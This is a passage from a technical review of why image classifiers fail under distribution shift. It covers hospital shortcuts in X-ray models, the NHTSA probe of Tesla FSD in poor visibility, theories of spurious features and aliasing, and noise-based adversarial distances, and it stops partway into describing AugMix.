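|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
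| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their scans together, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when each hospital's scans were tested separately. The combined score is higher because it also compares scans from different hospitals. About 91% of the scans with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Zech and colleagues found that, because of this imbalance, a program that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan scores 0.861.

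The network did at least as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals it had trained on. People often describe the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana as a failure at a new hospital, but the 0.931 was the misleading figure. The Indiana result is also imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the scans there showed pneumonia.

The networks trained on scans from a single hospital give better evidence of a real loss in performance. On Mount Sinai's scans, the network trained there scored 0.802 and the one trained at NIH scored 0.695. The gap was smaller on NIH's scans, where the NIH network scored 0.750 and the Mount Sinai network scored 0.717. Each comparison tested both networks on the same scans, so harder patients at one hospital cannot explain the gaps. Differences in labelling could explain them, because Mount Sinai's labels counted a scan as positive if the radiologist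 had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify which hospital a scan came from, and it was wrong on only 14 of 30,450 scans from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. The researchers also divided each NIH scan into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have solved the problem. Most of these clues are probably invisible to people, like the camera traces that Ramos and colleagues studied.

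Another network correctly identified which department of Mount Sinai had made each of 6,254 test scans. The emergency department and the wards used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency scans were in inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common among ward patients (41.1%) than emergency patients (32.8%), so even a network trained for a single hospital could use the machine as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

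A network's ability to identify the hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia classifier used that information. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues made five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only its division between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC on Indiana |
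|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the hospitals, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about equally well on both test sets. The more the rates differed, the better it did on the pooled scans. The researchers changed only the link between hospital and disease, so the hospital clue explains the high pooled scores. Scores in Indiana fell as the link grew stronger, which suggests that the network had learned less about the lungs. This is less certain because the confidence intervals for Indiana are wide and overlap.

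Zech and colleagues also measured false alarms with the network set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening program might. On the pooled scans, the network trained on both hospitals raised a false alarm for 29% of patients without pneumonia. On the Indiana scans, the rate was 77%, with about 2,900 false alarms and 38 of the 39 cases found. The rate was also 77% on the NIH scans alone, although NIH had supplied training scans. A hospital that bought the program based on the pooled result would therefore get far more false alarms than it expected, even if its own scans had been part of the training. These figures come from old scans, so no patient was affected.

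### Marks on X-rays and ink on skin

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, assigned a symbol to each of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart, and added symbols to 90% of the training X-rays. Of the marked X-rays, 90% got the symbols for the conditions the patient had, and the rest got the symbols for the conditions the patient did not have. Three radiologists had labelled the 234 test X-rays, which came from a different collection.

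| Model | AUC, no symbols | AUC, symbol on scans with the condition | AUC, symbol on scans without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on unmarked scans | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| ResNet-50, trained on marked scans | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| The same network after more training on unmarked scans | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP-type model with the same two rounds of training | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

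The first row is a control. Adding the symbols did not affect a network that had never seen them in training, so they did not hide anything important. The network trained on marked scans followed the symbols almost perfectly, even when they were wrong and the lungs and heart were fully visible. Yet it scored 0.872 on scans without symbols, slightly more than the control, so a hospital that tested it only on unmarked scans would not have detected the problem.

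The CLIP-type model, which learned from radiologists' written reports before it was trained on labels, relied less on the symbols. Palepu and Beam acknowledge that their symbols were probably more closely tied to the labels than marks in ordinary hospital data would be. The experiment shows that a mark can determine a classifier's decisions, but the near-total failure is not an estimate of how classifiers perform in hospitals. Palepu and Beam cite *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, as an example of the same risk with real marks that show the left or right side of the body.

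Ink on the skin could act as a similar clue if doctors tend to mark the moles that look most suspicious. Winkler and colleagues studied such markings in 2019. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a classifier meant to separate harmless moles from melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. The classifier rated several harmless moles as more serious when they had markings next to them. This significantly lowered its specificity, the share of harmless moles it labelled correctly.

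Mistaking a harmless mole for a dangerous one leads to unnecessary worry and perhaps surgery. Marked moles may look worse than unmarked ones even without the ink, so photographs of the same mole with and without ink are needed to be sure that the ink causes the error. The melanoma study kept photographs with surgical markings on the grounds that every lesion in it needed removal and none was harmless, so the markings could not cause this error.

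### Driving in glare, fog and dust

Official documents about driving systems start from accidents, so they lack the controls used in the X-ray studies. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, which a driver has to supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD switched on entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

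Tesla's FSD relies entirely on cameras. The company began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and alert the driver. NHTSA's investigation now centres on this software. Failing to warn the driver is a separate problem from failing to recognise what is on the road, but the two are most dangerous together.

NHTSA had identified nine crashes by the time it finished the first stage in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that a later update to the warning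 software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall (Electrek, *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*). In its opening summary for this stage, the agency estimated that 3.2 million vehicles were affected, up from 2.4 million in 2024, and listed six more incidents that might be related.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Another request concerned an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The investigation was still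 open on 6 August 2026, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests.

The documents contain little about darkness. For this investigation, reduced visibility means conditions the vehicle cannot counter, such as fog or a light shining into the camera. NHTSA notes that headlights may deal with ordinary darkness and wipers with ordinary rain.

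The nine crashes do not prove that poor visibility was the cause, because NHTSA was looking for crashes in poor visibility. Glare and fog also make it harder for the person supervising to notice danger. However, FSD repeatedly failed to detect a vehicle ahead, which points to the cameras or the recognition software rather than to something like the steering. Poor visibility is also a plausible cause because classifiers were much less accurate on overexposed photographs in laboratory tests of camera settings. A direct test would be to drive FSD towards the same obstacle with and without artificial fog, or to run it on recorded footage before and after adding glare.

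The documents also do not give a failure rate. Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles would be meaningless, because it ignores how far each car drove with FSD on and in what weather. Suppose that FSD had driven a billion miles in total, 1% of them in poor visibility. Nine crashes would then be 9 per billion miles overall, but 900 per billion miles in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, including manual driving, but not by weather. Those figures would help with the overall rate, but the rate in fog would remain unknown.

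The number of crashes is also uncertain. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's internal data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. In a separate case, NHTSA announced an audit of Tesla's crash reporting in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), because many reports were submitted several months or more after the crashes.

A driving system can also make the opposite error and brake when there is no danger. The day NHTSA sent its 24 requests, it closed a separate investigation into unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Software that needs stronger evidence of an obstacle before it brakes will make fewer of these errors but miss more real obstacles. In one of the 24 requests, NHTSA asks Tesla whether its efforts to reduce false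 braking in poor visibility had such side effects.

### A snack bag and a gun

In October 2025, a security-camera system at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, classified a snack bag as a gun. The public record may not establish why. The shape of the bag, the way someone held it, the light, and motion blur are all possible reasons. The error may not be a case of brittleness, since a person shown the same frame might also have hesitated.

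The operator could investigate by rerunning the system on the same footage with the background masked, the exposure changed or the bag replaced by another object. If the alarm disappeared when only the background changed, context would be a cause. Without such a test, the case is consistent with the errors researchers have produced by editing images, but does not establish the cause.

The system's settings could also have caused the alarm. A school that doesn't want to miss a real gun has reason to accept alarms on weak evidence, and some of these will be false even if the detector handles changes in light and background well.

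It is also nearly impossible to infer the error rate from a single alarm. If a school had 100 cameras and its software checked one frame per second from each for seven hours a day, it would check about 2.5 million frames a day, or 450 million in a 180-day school year. One false alarm a year would be an extremely low error rate per frame, though still a serious matter for the person wrongly flagged. If nobody brought a gun to the school that year, every alarm would be false, however accurate the detector was.

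## Mathematical explanations and tests of them

Zech and colleagues found that a network scored higher on pooled X-rays when the hospital predicted pneumonia more strongly, because the network used the hospital as a clue. A short calculation shows why an accurate classifier would use such a clue and why doing so causes errors elsewhere.

### How sand can outweigh a cow

Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels, and its training set contains equal numbers of each. Camels stand on sand in 95% of their photographs and on grass in 5%, while for cows the figures are reversed. Sand is therefore 19 times as likely with a camel as with a cow. In one blurred photograph, the visible animal favours "cow" by 10 to 1. If the two clues are independent for a given kind of animal, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds:

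$$\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid\text{animal, sand})}{P(\text{camel}\mid\text{animal, sand})}=10\times\frac{1}{19}=\frac{10}{19}$$

The probability of a cow is 10/29, or about 34%, so the classifier should answer "camel". Of every 29 training photographs with these clues, 19 show camels on average, and no other rule using the same clues would make fewer errors. If cows and camels are equally common on sand in later photographs, the sand gives no information about which animal is shown, and the probability of a cow should be 10/11, or about 91%. A classifier that still divides the odds of a cow by 19 because of the sand will answer "camel" and get most of these photographs wrong.

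Now suppose that every animal is this unclear, so that 10 in 11 look like their own kind and 1 in 11 looks like the other. Since 19 is greater than 10, the best rule in training always follows the background:

| Rule | Accuracy with training backgrounds | Accuracy with unrelated backgrounds | Accuracy with swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best use of both clues | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Animal alone | 91% | 91% | 91% |

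The background adds 4 points in training and costs 41 points once it no longer predicts the animal.

A neural network can easily do this calculation. Logarithms turn the product of the odds into a sum, here ln 10 − ln 19 = −0.64. The last layer of a classifier also adds up weighted evidence, and softmax turns the difference between two scores into odds.

If the animal is clear enough to favour "cow" by 1,000 to 1, the probability of a cow on sand rises to 98%. The model therefore predicts that backgrounds mislead a classifier mostly when the object is unclear. The results of Bomatter and colleagues roughly fit this prediction, since the kind of scene affected their network least when the object was largest.

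Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a version with continuous clues. The object clue $x_{\text{inv}}$ and the background clue $x_{\text{sp}}$ both equal the label, +1 or −1, plus normally distributed noise with variances $\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$ and $\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2$. The log-odds are then

$$\frac{2x_{\text{inv}}}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2}+\frac{2x_{\text{sp}}}{\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2}$$

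The best classifier must use the background as long as the object clue is noisy. As that noise shrinks to zero, the classifier's label comes to depend only on the object. The paper prints standard deviations where the normal distribution gives variances, but this doesn't change its conclusion.

This model explains the direction of the background gap and many of the errors with pasted objects, such as when a network labels a monkey with a guitar as a person. But it doesn't explain why a network would use the background when the object is perfectly clear.

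### Backgrounds that a classifier does not need

To find such a reason, Nagarajan and colleagues studied deliberately easy tasks. Their theorems assume that the object's features determine the label without error and have the same distribution in training and in use. They also assume that, for a given label, the background is unrelated to the object's appearance. The background takes only two values in training, and the classifier receives it as a separate number. The classifier is linear, meaning that it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

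They first considered the max-margin classifier, the linear rule whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Equivalently, it is the rule with the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its own label.

Suppose a clear cow has an object clue of 1 and a half-hidden cow has 0.2. Grass is +1 and sand is −1, and camels have the same values with the signs reversed. The training set has few cows on sand, and all of them happen to be clear. A rule that uses only the animal needs a weight of 5, because the half-hidden cows on grass must also reach a score of 1. A rule with weights of 1.67 for the animal and 0.67 for the background does the same job with much smaller weights:

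| Photograph of a cow | Animal clue | Background clue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, on grass | 1 | +1 | 2.33 |
| Half hidden, on grass | 0.2 | +1 | 1.00 |
| Clear, on sand | 1 | −1 | 1.00 |
| Half hidden, on sand (absent from training) | 0.2 | −1 | −0.33 |

The last cow gets the label "camel", even though the animal clue alone separates all cows from all camels.

In general, let $r$ be the size of the object weights needed for the minority (cows on sand and camels on grass), divided by the size needed for the whole training set. With background values of ±1, and leaving out small correction terms, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background weight satisfies

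$$1-2\sqrt{r}\ \le\ w_{\text{sp}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{r}-1$$

When the minority is tiny, $r$ is close to 0 and the background weight must be close to 1 or above it. Swapping the background then lowers a score by about 2, enough to reverse the label of any example that only just scored 1. When $r$ is close to 1, the background weight must be close to 0. The theorem depends on the observation that larger training sets need larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this on two image collections but did not prove it. They suspect it happens because larger sets contain more of the rare, hard examples.

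They also tested the idea on neural networks. In one experiment, they added a line to the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and matched the line's colour to the class only in training. A ResNet lost at least about 10% accuracy when the match disappeared. In another experiment, every picture had a line in one colour channel regardless of its class, and the line was brighter in the test pictures, as if the camera had a fault. Accuracy fell by at least 27%. The line did not predict the class, but it changed pixel values that the network used to recognise the object. The second experiment therefore breaks the assumption that the classifier receives the two kinds of clue separately, and it suggests how a sensor fault could cause errors without any shortcut in the training data.

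### A clue that training is slow to unlearn

The max-margin rule ignores the background if every object is equally clear. Real training can still give the background some weight, because it stops before it reaches that rule. Suppose the object clue always equals the label and the background matches it in a share $p$ of the training examples. Let $a$ and $s$ be the weights on the object and the background. With the exponential loss, a standard penalty for low scores, the average loss is

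$$e^{-a}\left(p\,e^{-s}+(1-p)\,e^{s}\right)$$

The best background weight is $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for any value of $a$, which is 1.47 when $p$ is 95%. The background weight settles near that value while the object weight keeps growing, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the training time $t$. The ratio of background weight to object weight therefore shrinks like $1/\ln t$, so it is about half as large after a million steps as after a thousand. If the object weight has reached 6 when training stops, a clear cow on sand scores 6 − 1.47 = 4.53 and is labeled correctly. A partly hidden cow with an object clue of 0.2 scores 0.2 × 6 − 1.47 = −0.27 and is mislabeled.

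Nagarajan and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form for all their easy tasks in which the max-margin rule ignores the background. To test the effect separately in neural networks, they made two copies of each training image, one with a matching added feature and one with a conflicting feature. They duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones 10 to 1. Duplicates cannot change which examples lie nearest to the boundary, so the max-margin rule stays the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the added feature, for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

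These results explain how a background can influence a classifier that has enough information without it. They also fit Zech's experiment, in which changing only the disease rates at the two hospitals changed how useful the shortcut was. But the theorems apply to linear classifiers whose clues are supplied in advance, whereas a deep network has to learn how to recognise a cow.

### A bias towards simple clues

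Recognising green is probably easier to learn than recognising a cow from any angle. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a clue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary between classes needs to make the best use of it. One piece is enough if one class has low values and the other has high values, but the boundary needs two if one class has middling values and the other has either low or high values.

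One theorem covers networks with one hidden layer that receive two clues, one simpler than the other, and many inputs of pure noise. Either clue alone is enough for perfect accuracy. The theorem assumes small random starting weights, fixed output weights, at least on the order of $d^2$ training examples for $d$ inputs, and a constant number of training steps on large batches. After training, the weight on the simpler clue is roughly $\sqrt d$ times the weight on the other, ignoring logarithmic factors.

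Intuitively, this result arises because the first training steps increase the weight on an input roughly in proportion to its average product with the label. For the simple clue, high values go with one label and low values with the other, so this average is large. For the two-piece clue, the low and high values belong to the same class, so they cancel out.

Shah and colleagues built pictures with a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the photographs between classes did not change their predictions, although one of the four, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone. In a separate test with artificial data, smaller networks relied on a simple clue that was right 95% of the time and ignored more complicated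 clues that were always right.

Natural photographs do not produce such an extreme preference. Xiao's ResNet-50 still recognised most objects on random-class backgrounds, so it must have used the objects. Shah and colleagues conjecture that their findings on artificial pictures extend to real backgrounds. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had studied this bias on partly artificial images because they lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature.

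The bias can be avoided in training. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that, in small networks trained on similar collages, changing the activation function, the simple function a network applies to each response, steered learning towards either the digit or the photograph.

### Can the object catch up?

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that learning a strong shortcut first can prevent a network from later learning to recognise the object. In their task, the correct label depends on whether two inputs are equal, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The network has two layers, and training adjusts both.

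The theorem covers very strong shortcuts, for which λ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of inputs $d$ grows. Training lasts about as long as the network would need to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. Accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% where it fails.

The network learns the shortcut sooner than the true rule because the shortcut predicts the label on its own. Once the network classifies most examples confidently and correctly, those examples contribute little to further training. The exceptions, from which it could learn the true rule, are too rare to make up for this.

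With weaker shortcuts, the network eventually learned the true rule in simulations, though it also kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar give a simplified calculation for a single unit of the network, in which the true rule grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

The rate is about 0.28 with 5% exceptions and about 0.014, or 20 times lower, with 0.1%. Adding a few photographs of cows on sand could therefore matter more than adding many of cows on grass. This is only an extrapolation, because no one has measured these quantities for a network trained on photographs.

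*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) explains the effect of more data differently, by comparing learning to finding the shortest message that describes a rule and then corrects its errors. Suppose a background rule takes 10 bits to describe and is wrong 5% of the time, while an object rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the background rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per image, so the object rule gives the shorter message only above roughly 3,500 images. The theory also predicts that more data can do harm, because learning a complicated but unreliable clue may shorten the message once there are enough images.

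Kasetty and colleagues found the predicted sequence of rules on a partly artificial test, but in Xiao's experiment, training on 16 times as many images barely changed the background gap. Both results could hold if the switch between rules requires far more images, or if the background remains useful alongside the object. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) takes a more measurable approach for regression problems by linking the strength of the correlation and the simplicity of the background to statistical properties of the data.

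Together, these theories plausibly explain the carton watermark and the hospital shortcut. They do not predict how many points of accuracy a particular network will lose, because nobody knows how "simple" grass or a watermark is for that network.

### Why a one-pixel shift can matter

When a whole picture moves by one pixel, the cow and the grass move together, so shortcuts offer no obvious explanation for a flip. Azulay and Weiss trace part of the problem to subsampling. Without it, a filter's responses would simply move with the picture, and their total would stay the same. A network that keeps every second response, known as a stride of 2, can lose this property:

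| Responses at positions 0 to 4 | Total over even positions | Total over odd positions |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blurred: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving the picture by one pixel has the same effect as switching between the two columns. The sharp response disappears, while the total of the blurred response does not change.

The sampling theorem requires the sampling rate to be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. If the samples are too far apart, fine detail shows up as a false coarse pattern. This error, called aliasing, causes the moiré patterns in photographs of finely striped shirts.

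Let $r(x)$ be the response at position $x$, and let $x_i$ be the positions that the network keeps. Azulay and Weiss call a response shiftable if the kept values are enough to reconstruct all the others with a fixed function $B$:

$$r(x)=\sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i)$$

Adding up both sides over all positions gives

$$\sum_x r(x)=\sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i)=K\sum_i r(x_i)$$

where $K$ is a constant. The total on the left does not change when the picture moves, so the total of the kept responses cannot change either. Since many networks end by averaging their responses over the picture, shiftable responses would give them a stable label. The proof assumes that the pattern stays inside the picture and that nothing new enters at the edge.

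Blurring before subsampling does not fully solve the problem, because networks also apply nonlinear steps. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.3 from each kept response in the blurred example and sets negative results to zero. If subsampling keeps the even positions, 0.5 becomes 0.2, but if it keeps the odd positions, both values of 0.25 become zero, so the total again depends on the shift.

Vision transformers have a similar weakness, although most of them subsample only once. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) write in *Alias-Free ViT* that cutting a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels is equivalent to applying filters with a stride of 16. Shifting the picture by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the fixed patch grid as a separate source of aliasing.

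### Testing the aliasing explanation

The figure of nearly 30% from the opening section comes from small pictures in a larger frame. Azulay and Weiss found far fewer flips with ordinary cropping. They tested trained networks from two software libraries, PyTorch and Keras:

| Network | Moved crop, PyTorch | Moved crop, Keras | Moved within black frame, PyTorch | Moved within black frame, Keras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
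| VGG16 | 6.2% | 5% | 18% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.1% | 14% | 20% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.8% | not tested | 19% | not tested |

The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same basic design, yet their flip rates with ordinary cropping are 6% and 14%. Differences in training or software details must therefore matter too.

The best evidence for the role of subsampling comes from a network that doesn't use it. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, this network was about as accurate as a similar one with subsampling, roughly 80%, and the label it gave a picture never changed when the picture moved. Running such a network on large photographs would take far more computation.

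Training also affects the flip rate. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and most of ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers are close-ups of the dog's face. Azulay and Weiss compared test photographs with their ten most similar training images. With ordinary cropping, the flip rate was close to zero for the most typical photographs and close to 30% for the least typical. Networks seem to learn to tolerate shifts in familiar kinds of picture, but not shifts in general. Blurring before subsampling helped only a little, and up to 20% of labels still changed for atypical photographs.

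### The label and the representation

Shifman and Weiss tested newer models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, chosen so that the object stayed in view. They moved the crop by one pixel and checked whether the label changed. They also checked whether the shift changed the representation, the list of numbers a network computes before it assigns a label. They used the representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and counted a change if the shifted photograph had a different match.

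| Model | Label changes, average shift | Label changes, worst shift | Match changes, average shift | Match changes, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 10.2% |

Shifman and Weiss highlight match changes of about 40% for OpenCLIP and DINOv2, but these are not classification errors. If a class contains several very similar pictures of golf balls, a tiny change in the representation can change which picture is closest while the label stays "golf ball". Match changes matter for image search, but the relevant worst-case figures for a classifier are 6.6% and 14.6%.

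AFC is a convolutional network with filters designed to prevent aliasing. Its classification stays the same when a picture shifts cyclically, so that pixels leaving one side return on the other. A real camera movement brings in new pixels, and this still changed some of AFC's classifications. The low rate of these changes supports the aliasing explanation, but the fact that some occurred shows that the theorem's assumption about image edges matters in practice.

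Michaeli and Soudry applied the same idea to a vision transformer. They replaced the patch-cutting step with several smaller reductions in resolution, each with a filter to remove detail too fine for the new grid. They also replaced ordinary attention, the step that mixes information among patches, with a form that uses totals over the whole picture, which do not change when the picture shifts. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 82.0% to 81.8%. Under the worst cyclic shift of up to three pixels, in half-pixel steps, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 81.1%. The new model also did better than the original when they moved the crop, but it was not perfectly stable. Training took 487 hours instead of 69.

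### Classifying the same crop

Shifman and Weiss propose a method that works with any trained classifier. Their program scores every 140-by-140 crop of a 224-by-224 picture with a fixed formula and gives the classifier only the crop with the highest score. If the camera moves slightly, the same crop usually still has the highest score at its new position, so the classifier receives exactly the same pixels. The formula does not need to find the object, and one version just multiplies the pixels by a fixed set of random numbers.

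Suppose that crops can start at $m$ different positions along each side of the picture, and that every crop is equally likely to win. The share of pictures for which some shift of up to $\Delta$ pixels changes the label is then at most

$$1-\left(\frac{m-2\Delta}{m+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

With 224 − 140 + 1 = 85 positions, the limit is 1 − (83/87)², or 9%, for a one-pixel shift. For a nine-pixel shift it is 58%, which is a very weak guarantee.

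The measured results were better, because a good classifier often gives the same label to different crops. With DINOv2, the share of labels changed by the worst one-pixel shift fell from 6.6% to 1.3%, and the share of matches changed fell from 37.6% to 5.3%. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7% with the random formula and to 82.4% with one that detects distinct bright or dark regions. With OpenCLIP and the random formula, label changes fell from 14.6% to 2.1% and accuracy fell from 69.3% to 67.8%.

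The lower accuracy is unsurprising because the chosen crop contains only 39% of the picture. The method also leaves the network as sensitive to shifts as before and only avoids showing it the shifted version. It offers no guarantee for shifts of a fraction of a pixel, which also occur when a real camera moves.

Aliasing can explain why a classifier's prediction changes when a camera or a pasted object moves slightly. It probably contributes to prediction changes between video frames too, but those frames also differ in focus, pose and compression, so the theory does not show how much of the effect is due to aliasing. It also cannot explain why a new background lowers accuracy when the object stays in the same place.

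### Random noise and the nearest error

Random noise moves an image in a different sense, by changing all its pixel values independently. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect errors under such noise to adversarial perturbations. They treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. If the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat, the distance $d$ from the image to the nearest error is

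$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\mu$ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $\mu$.

The formula works because only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can cause an error. That part has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ however many pixels the image has. Suppose 1% of noisy copies cause errors when $\sigma$ is 0.1. The nearest error is then 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, away. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the whole noise pattern typically has a length of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54. An attacker who knows the right direction therefore needs a change only about 1/24 as large as the random one. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the fraction is about 1/170.

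A classifier can therefore have a low average error rate even when the nearest error is very close to the original image. Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that applies to error regions of any shape, not just those with a flat boundary. Under this theorem, at least half of the noisy copies are no farther from an error than the distance given by the formula. The first result instead gives the distance from the original image.

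On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the nearest errors that Ford and colleagues could find were mostly about as far away as the flat-boundary formula predicts, but individual images can differ. For a picture of a panda, noise produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, so the formula predicts an error with that label at a distance of 0.246. They found one at 0.189. They also found an error with the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024, so the rate of one wrong label is a poor guide to the distance of the nearest error of any kind.

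If the two problems are linked, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to adversarial perturbations, and that training on adversarial perturbations improved accuracy under noise. The benefit did not extend to every kind of corruption. The table gives accuracy on the corruptions in ImageNet-C for an Inception v3 network, averaged over five severities:

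| Training | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | JPEG | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 40.3% | 40.3% | 56.2% | 60.0% | 45.2% |
| Images with Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 43.4% | 63.6% | 54.0% | 39.0% |

Fog and low contrast change neighbouring pixels together, so a theory of independent noise does not cover them. Even a slight departure from independent noise can sharply reduce accuracy. The noise-trained network scored 57% under the strongest Gaussian noise when it received the images directly, but 10% on the published files, which have light JPEG compression. Ford and colleagues describe the difference between the two versions of the images as hard for a person to see.

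### Failures without a tested theory

Several failures in earlier sections do not fit any of these explanations well. A context model can explain why an object gets a new label that suits a pasted neighbour, but not why a detector stops finding a distant object. Aliasing could explain why the effect depends on the pasted object's exact position, but not how it reaches an object that has not moved. Rosenfeld and colleagues favour feature interference, but this explanation does not yet give a formula for how the effect should weaken with distance.

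The detectors that Zlotnikov and colleagues tested missed more objects in the most typical scenes than in moderately typical ones. If context acted only as evidence for the label, they should have missed the fewest in the most typical scenes. To test whether typical scenes themselves cause misses, researchers would need to place the same object, at the same size and position, in scenes that differ only in how well they suit it. The editing would have to be equally visible in each scene.

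## Trials of remedies

Some remedies have already come up in the experiments above. Training on random backgrounds almost closed the background gap, choosing among camera settings avoided bad exposures, and classifying a fixed crop made predictions change less often after small shifts. Each targets one known change, but images in actual use will also vary in ways nobody planned for. The most important results below are therefore those from tests that a remedy was not built for.

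### AugMix step by step

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images as well as the originals. Its weakness is that a network can learn the particular alterations without becoming more tolerant in general. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to prevent this by making the alterations as varied as possible. For each training photograph, their program does the following:

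1. It picks one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing its number of brightness levels, and applies them in a row. It does this three times, which gives three altered copies.
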